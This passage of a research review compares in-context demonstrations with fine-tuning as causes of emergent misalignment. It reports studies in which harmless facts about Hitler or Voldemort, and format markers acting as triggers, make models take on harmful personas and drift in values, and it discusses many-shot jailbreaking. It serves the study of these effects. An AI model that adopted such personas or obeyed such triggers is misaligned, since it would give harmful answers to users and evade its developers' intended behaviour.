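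Neither team measured attention, so nobody knows whether the share of attention on demonstrations fell when the question was unrelated, or whether documents got less attention than demonstrations. Liu and colleagues examined the activations of one open model, gpt-oss-20B, and found a direction that was strongest when the prompt contained both harmful advice and an instruction to follow it. Steering the model away from that direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%. Some random directions lowered it at least as much, so the direction doesn't appear to cause the misaligned answers, though it is correlated with them.

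### Narrow and varied examples

An older finding suggests a narrower reach. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reported that examples of bad behaviour from a single topic generally did not carry over to a different topic, while examples from many topics did.

Relevance gating can explain this, because a varied set is more likely to contain an example close to the new question. Inference of a broad character can also explain it, because a reckless answer about a second subject is better evidence of a broadly reckless character than another reckless answer about money.

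Varied demonstrations also help with harmless tasks when the query comes from a different source. Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, had models decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. Choosing the demonstrations most similar to the query worked best when the demonstrations were also film reviews, but a method that balanced similarity against variety did better when they were Amazon product reviews.

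The harmless falsehoods covered many subjects, from bullfighting to tin-foil hats, which may partly explain why they did as much damage as openly harmful advice on one subject. The kind of falsehood also mattered. In experiments by Afonin and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 32.6% with examples that endorsed conspiracy theories, but only 3.1% with logical errors, such as denying that all positive numbers are positive. For Grok 4, the rates were 12.7% and zero. Someone who believes in conspiracies is probably a worse source of advice on most subjects than someone who gets a tautology wrong, and is certainly more common in ordinary text.

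## The same examples used as demonstrations and as training data

Most evidence of a difference between prompting and fine-tuning comes from comparing one team's prompted models with another team's fine-tuned models. The examples, models and test questions usually differ too, and any of those differences could produce a gap in results. A few studies have used the same examples, or nearly the same ones, for both methods.

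### What has to be equal

A comparison of demonstrations with training should use the same examples and the same model. The two methods should also produce the behaviour equally often on its original subject, because Mukherjee and colleagues found a line relating the rate of a trained behaviour on its own subject to its rate on another. Suppose that line has a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of −1 on a probit scale, and that demonstrations and training both follow it. If demonstrations make a model reckless on 20% of questions about money, it will be reckless on about 7% of questions about loneliness. If training makes it reckless on 90% of questions about money, the figure for loneliness will be about 41%. Training would seem to reach much further only because it taught the original behaviour better.

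The amount of exposure to the examples is harder to match. Three passes over 300 training examples amount to 900 presentations, while 32 demonstrations all appear in the prompt at once, and nobody knows how many training presentations equal one demonstration. Comparing the two methods at equal performance on the original task avoids most of this problem.

The format of the training data can change how far training spreads, even when the examples stay the same. Zhao and colleagues, in their work on system prompts, cite earlier findings that a trait appears less often elsewhere if the training prompt describes it. Training only the last layers also makes unsafe advice spread less. A difference in spread between demonstrations and fine-tuning could therefore depend on which kind of fine-tuning the researchers chose.

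Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* that the scores must also be comparable across the two methods. A trained model is given the test text alone, while a prompted model is given it after a list of examples. If one model assigns the text a higher probability, the cause could be the different input rather than better learning.

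### Harmless facts about Hitler

Berczi and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a series of questions and answers in which an unnamed speaker described Adolf Hitler's life. The answers included facts such as his birthplace, daily habits and favourite music, but no single fact was harmful or enough to identify him. They then asked the model five questions about identity, such as the speaker's name and year of birth, and five unrelated ones, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times, in separate conversations.

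After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time, and this rate rose along the S-shaped curve of the log-odds model that Bigelow and colleagues proposed. As the model took on the identity, its alignment score on the unrelated questions fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. With 32 facts, the score was between 20 and 30. GPT-4.1 took on the identity about 90% of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

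Hitler's taste in music has little to do with gender roles, the subject of another of the five questions. If attention filtered examples by topic, it should have kept the music example from influencing the answer about gender roles.

On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell less, from about 91 to 74. Many of the added questions, particularly those on AI and society, were not very sensitive to the persona. This apparent limit on reach is more likely due to how much Hitler's answers would differ from an ordinary assistant's than to topical distance. A question about ruling the world is about as far from his childhood in Austria as a question about AI, but his answer to it would probably differ more from an assistant's.

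Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended the experiment to nine personas and thirteen models. It took between 3 and 10 facts for models to adopt a persona's identity more than half the time. Models given facts about harmless figures adopted the identity fully with almost no misalignment, while those given facts about harmful figures expressed the figure's characteristic views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. So the misalignment depends on whom the facts describe, and isn't just a side effect of a long, odd prompt weakening safety training.

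### The examples that worked only in training

Berczi's team also tested three other sets of examples in prompts, made up of German city names, Israeli dishes and bird names. Even with up to 90 demonstrations, these had essentially no effect on the model's persona. All three sets came from earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on narrow data had changed models broadly. In the bird experiment, a model trained on archaic names took on the character of someone living in the 1800s (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*).

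This is the best evidence in these studies that training reaches further than demonstrations. Berczi's team suggest that a prompt can only bring out a coherent persona that was well represented in pretraining, and that lists of cities or birds don't correspond to such a persona. This explanation is incomplete, because a model that talks like someone from the 1800s after training on bird names must be able to represent such a speaker.

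The problem may be that the examples are ambiguous. Old bird names fit a modern speaker copying from an old bird book as well as they fit a nineteenth-century speaker. More names of the same kind don't distinguish the two, just as more bad financial advice doesn't show whether an adviser is reckless about everything. Training on the same examples may resolve the ambiguity differently, because it tends to favour whichever solution needs the smaller change in weights. Biographical answers are less ambiguous because they are explicitly about the speaker.

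Relevance gating alone could explain why the bird names failed, but it would also need to explain why Hitler's musical taste had an effect, since both are remote from politics. Perhaps, when a question asks what "you" think, some attention heads attend to earlier statements about the speaker, whatever their topic, and a list of birds contains none.

### A gate made of tags

Berczi's team also deliberately made the effect of some examples depend on markers in the prompt. They mixed equal numbers of facts about Hitler and ordinary assistant answers, such as a statement that an AI has no birthplace. Each Hitler example had one marker at its start and another at its end, and the assistant examples had none. When the final question had the same markers, the model identified as Hitler nearly 100% of the time. Without them, it stayed closer to the normal assistant.

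In a second version, the markers were on the assistant examples instead. The model then answered marked questions as the assistant and unmarked ones as Hitler, so the markers themselves had no sinister meaning to it. In both versions, the shift was faster for the marked examples.

The question was worded the same with and without markers, so it was equally close in topic to the facts, and the gate responded only to format. An attention head could produce this by matching the markers around the question to those around the examples. Kim's team found that a formatting instruction could also control when a persona appeared. Relevance gating is real in this sense, but a few tokens can determine whether the same facts affect the answer to a question about gender roles or leave it nearly unchanged.

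Training can produce the same kind of gate. Berczi's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 marked facts about Hitler, along with the model's own ordinary answers. The model then took on Hitler's persona 60% of the time on marked questions. When the prompt also contained marked assistant answers, the figure fell to 0%. Unmarked assistant answers with much the same content raised it to 72%.

The model seems to have treated evidence about its identity from marked text separately from evidence in unmarked text, and the unmarked answers perhaps sharpened the contrast between the two. If it had simply added up all the evidence, it would have moved towards the assistant in both cases.

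### Undoing a trained persona from the prompt

In another experiment, Berczi's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the 90 facts without markers for up to five passes, then tried to undo the effect with demonstrations of normal assistant answers. After two passes, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the demonstrations recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, the model identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the demonstrations recovered only 14% of the lost alignment.

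Demonstrations and training may act on the same quantity, with training able to push it much further. This could explain the results without assuming that training eventually reaches a level prompts can't affect. In log-odds, 71% is 0.9 and 99% is 4.6. If the demonstrations subtract 3 from both, the first rate falls to 11% and the second only to 83%, so the same shift removes 85% of the persona in one case and 16% in the other. The observed figures are for alignment rather than identity, so the comparison is loose, but the pattern is similar.

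In the models trained for one or two passes, the first few demonstrations (four or eight assistant answers) made the model identify as Hitler more often. Berczi's team think that the question-and-answer layout first triggered what the model had learned from its training data, and that the content of the answers took effect only later. If so, the trained persona depended partly on a familiar format to appear.

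### What the model represents as true

A model that answers as Hitler may only be playing a part. One reader tried a version of the experiment with all the facts in a single message, and Llama sometimes commented that they looked like clues to someone's profile. Berczi's team agreed that personas from demonstrations are "largely role-play", but added that early experiments suggested personas from training go deeper.

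Sturgeon's team looked for that depth inside the model. They trained a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to score a statement as true or false, on 800 true and 800 false statements. They then applied it to claims now known to be false that a historical figure would have believed. One claim for Charles Darwin was that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. For comparison, they used false claims on similar topics that the figure would have rejected.

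Researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B fifteen historical personas through a system prompt, up to 32 biographical facts, or fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. All three methods lowered the probe's scores for false claims in general, but less for claims the figure would have believed. The difference between the two reductions was 0.46 for the facts, 0.86 for the system prompt and 0.93 for fine-tuning.

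So training had about twice the effect of demonstrations on this measure, but the system prompt had nearly as much effect as training. Even training raised the figure's mistaken beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. When someone challenged these beliefs, the model usually backed down, and defended them 14% of the time.

Fine-tuning for emergent misalignment, by contrast, raised the probe's scores for false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28 on the same scale, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. Sturgeon's team also trained characters with the same recipe and number of samples as the misaligned models, and these still showed smaller shifts. Both kinds of training change the weights, so how deep a persona goes must depend on more than whether it came from weights or from a prompt.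 Sturgeon's team acknowledge that the probe may also respond to how plausible or coherent a statement is, as well as its truth.

The behavioural results don't isolate the effect of training. The model took on the persona's identity in 50.4% of answers with 32 facts in the prompt, and in 98.4% after fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned model also had a system prompt describing the character during testing, and that prompt alone produced 100%. The 300 training examples also differed from the facts and were nearly ten times as numerous.

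The 50.4% is also an average over very different cases, with famous people reaching 80–100% and obscure ones staying at 0%. The layout and type of facts were the same for both, so attention to relevant text is unlikely to explain the difference. More likely, the demonstrations work by helping the model retrieve information about a person that it already learned in training.

Some of the internal effect wasn't specific to the person. In an earlier layer, the difference was 0.88 for matching facts, 0.67 for a mixture of facts about the other figures, and 0.33 for neutral encyclopedia-style facts. But in the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only matching facts had a positive effect.

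### Two sentences that outdid training

A system prompt, like demonstrations, acts only through attention, so it helps test whether attention is what limits demonstrations. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues made GPT-4.1 play Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, in four ways. They scored how firmly it held the identity and how far its answers to questions involving values drifted towards harm, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

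| Method | Strength of identity | Drift in values |
|---|---|---|
| 32 demonstrations | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning with a trigger, trigger present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

Demonstrations changed the model's values much less than ordinary fine-tuning did, as the attention-based explanation predicts. But the system prompt changed them most, and fine-tuning with a trigger changed them no more than demonstrations did. With another model as judge, the scores were similar and the methods ranked in the same order.

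The wording of the system prompt seems to matter most. When the researchers cut it to a bare statement that the model was Voldemort, the identity score was still 0.85, but the drift in values fell to 0.18. The text they removed was an instruction to answer everything in character. Demonstrations don't include that instruction either, so the model can infer who is speaking and still give its usual refusal to a question about silencing journalists.

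These four figures come from one model and one character, and the identity scores differ, so they aren't a matched test of demonstrations against training. Other models can react differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed with demonstrations, and even the system prompt gave it only a fraction of the identity strength it gave Llama.

### Forecasting fine-tuning from a prompt

If demonstrations had the same effects as training, a developer could predict what fine-tuning would do by putting a few training examples in a prompt. Such forecasts can fail badly. Researchers who tried to build one started from the view that ordinary demonstrations are a poor guide outside the training subject. They gave emergent misalignment as an example of something that appears only in training, but Afonin and colleagues also got misalignment from narrow demonstrations in some models.

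In one case, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 4B to call places by their former German names, such as Danzig for Gdańsk, Poland. They then asked which country suffers most from aggression and which is too aggressive. The trained model answered "Poland" and "German". The original model, given examples in the prompt instead, answered "Ukraine" and "Russia", so the old place names apparently had no effect on its answers.

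The researchers then trained a model to make these forecasts. It saw examples of advice on one subject, such as careers, and a question on another, such as finance, and learned to answer as a model fine-tuned on those examples would. They trained it on 50 subjects and kept another 50 for testing. The 4-billion-parameter version predicted how harmful the fine-tuned models' answers would be, and did better than ordinary demonstrations even on the new subjects. A half-billion-parameter version failed. On the place names, a forecasting model trained on other material answered "Belgium" and "Montenegro", which was no better than before.

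The successful forecasts are evidence against the idea that attention can't carry information between distant subjects. The career examples were still only in the prompt, and they influenced the answer on finance through attention. But the extra training could have changed the attention heads, so attention in the original model might have blocked that influence. The forecasts also don't show what happens with more surprising effects of fine-tuning. The researchers tried to reproduce several of those effects by fine-tuning models with up to 14 billion parameters, but the effects didn't appear.

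### The same pairs of numbers in the same order

In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) controlled the comparison much more tightly. Each example was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 with one of two nonsense labels. When the pairs were plotted as points on a grid, a straight line separated the two labels. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B the same pairs in the same order, either as demonstrations or as training data, with up to 200 for each label. They then tested it on all 10,000 possible pairs.

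Accuracy was similar for both methods and rose at a similar speed, but the mistakes differed. With demonstrations, the model tended to reuse an earlier pair's label for new pairs that shared a number with it. For example, if the prompt labelled (12, 80) "Baz", the model would lean towards "Baz" for other pairs beginning with 12, even those far away on the grid. The model was matching the number itself, which is close to the strictest form of relevance gating.

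The model also acted as if the task were to decide which number is larger. Its answers fit a line that was steeper than the true one at 30 degrees and shallower than the true one at 60 degrees. This bias affected the whole grid. Fine-tuning also worked better for some angles than others, but its bias towards the diagonal was weaker.

A third effect of demonstrations was even less selective. If the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the model gave every queried pair whichever label came next in the sequence. This pattern had nothing to do with the numbers, yet the model followed it even when the prompt contained the most relevant demonstration possible, a copy of the query with the opposite label. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

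Fine-tuning collapsed the model's middle-layer activations for the 10,000 pairs into two opposite directions, one for each label. The collapse was milder with low-rank adapters. With demonstrations, the activations kept much more information about the individual pairs. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast between fine-tuning and demonstrations.

Such a collapse might help a behaviour spread. If fine-tuning on bad advice made a model represent every request mainly by whether to answer recklessly, the subject of the request would matter less. But Confavreux's team tested only pairs from the original task, not unrelated questions, and found only a correlation between the collapse and the different mistakes.

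### Languages made of digits

Ghosh's team did vary the distance from the original task. They invented languages defined by rules for building strings of tokens, such as a rule that a certain symbol may become "3 1" or "1 2 3". A model was given strings from one language, without instructions, and then had to tell new correct strings from incorrect ones that differed by a single edit. It passed if it gave the correct strings higher probability, so the scores of prompted and fine-tuned models can be compared.

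The researchers tested 18 open models with 0.5 billion to 13 billion parameters. On the original language, fine-tuning usually worked better than demonstrations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, every model scored above 0.99 after enough fine-tuning, often on 512 strings. With up to 32 demonstrations, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. With equal numbers of examples, demonstrations came close to fine-tuning in a few models, including Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

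They then changed one to five of the rules to make languages increasingly unlike the original. Fine-tuning and demonstrations did about equally well on these languages, and both did well only on the one nearest the original. Fine-tuning's performance therefore fell more, at least in the models where it started ahead. If models could apply what they learned to distant inputs through weight changes but not through attention, the performance of demonstrations should have fallen more.

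This is weaker evidence than it seems against a general rule that training reaches further. The distant languages have different grammars, so a model that kept applying the original rules would get them wrong. A low score could mean that what the model learned didn't spread, or that it spread but didn't help. Tests of recklessness don't have this ambiguity, because a model can give a reckless answer on almost any subject.

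The model also learned in increasingly different ways from demonstrations and from fine-tuning. Its losses on individual strings under the two methods were positively correlated, but the correlation tended to fall as the number of examples grew. Demonstrations were more sensitive than fine-tuning to the choice of tokens, and worked worst with tokens that the model had rarely seen in pretraining.

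On ordinary language, however, Ghosh's team found that fine-tuning generalized better to new data than demonstrations did. They used MNLI, a standard set of sentence pairs for testing logical inference. They point out that models may have seen such public data in pretraining, and that nobody can measure distances between natural-language tasks as precisely as between artificial languages. These are reasons to trust the artificial languages more as a controlled test, but those results may not carry over to bad advice, which is written in ordinary language.

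### How fair the comparisons are

The table sets the main comparisons against the requirements for a fair match.

| Study | Examples | Performance on the original task | Dose | Format | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berczi and colleagues, facts about Hitler | Same kind of facts | Varies with the number of facts or passes | Up to 32 facts, or 90 facts over up to five passes | Questions and answers in both | GPT-4.1 used both ways |
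| Sturgeon and colleagues | Different | 50% and 98% identity | 32 facts, or 300 answers over three passes | Trained model also had a system prompt | Same |
| Confavreux and colleagues | Same, in the same order | Similar | Same number of examples | Number pairs with labels in both | Same |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Same | Training usually better | Same number, with the best number of passes or repeats for each | Strings without instructions in both | Same, for each of 18 models |

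The number-pair experiment comes closest to a fair comparison between demonstrations and training, but it includes no unrelated questions. The artificial-language experiments measured distance from the examples and found no advantage for training, though the two methods didn't start from equal performance. The persona studies include the kind of question that matters for emergent misalignment, but their comparison of the two methods is the least closely matched.

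These differences can be explained without a topical gate. Training gave the model more exposure to the examples, and in one study it also included a system prompt. A two-sentence instruction in the prompt had a larger effect than fine-tuning, and markers could change whether the model used the same facts even when the subject stayed the same. In the number-pair task, the model's bias towards numbers it had already seen does look like gating, but it disappeared as soon as the labels formed a simple pattern.

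The bird-name result is harder to dismiss, because 90 demonstrations is a fairly large number and they still had essentially no effect. A fair test would first check that the prompted model uses archaic names for new birds as reliably as the trained one does. If it does, but still answers questions about politics like a modern assistant, then training has changed more of the model's behavior than prompting did with the same examples. The researchers could then add an instruction to answer every question as the person who wrote the list would. If the model began to write like someone from the 1800s, attention was already able to carry the necessary information before they added the instruction.
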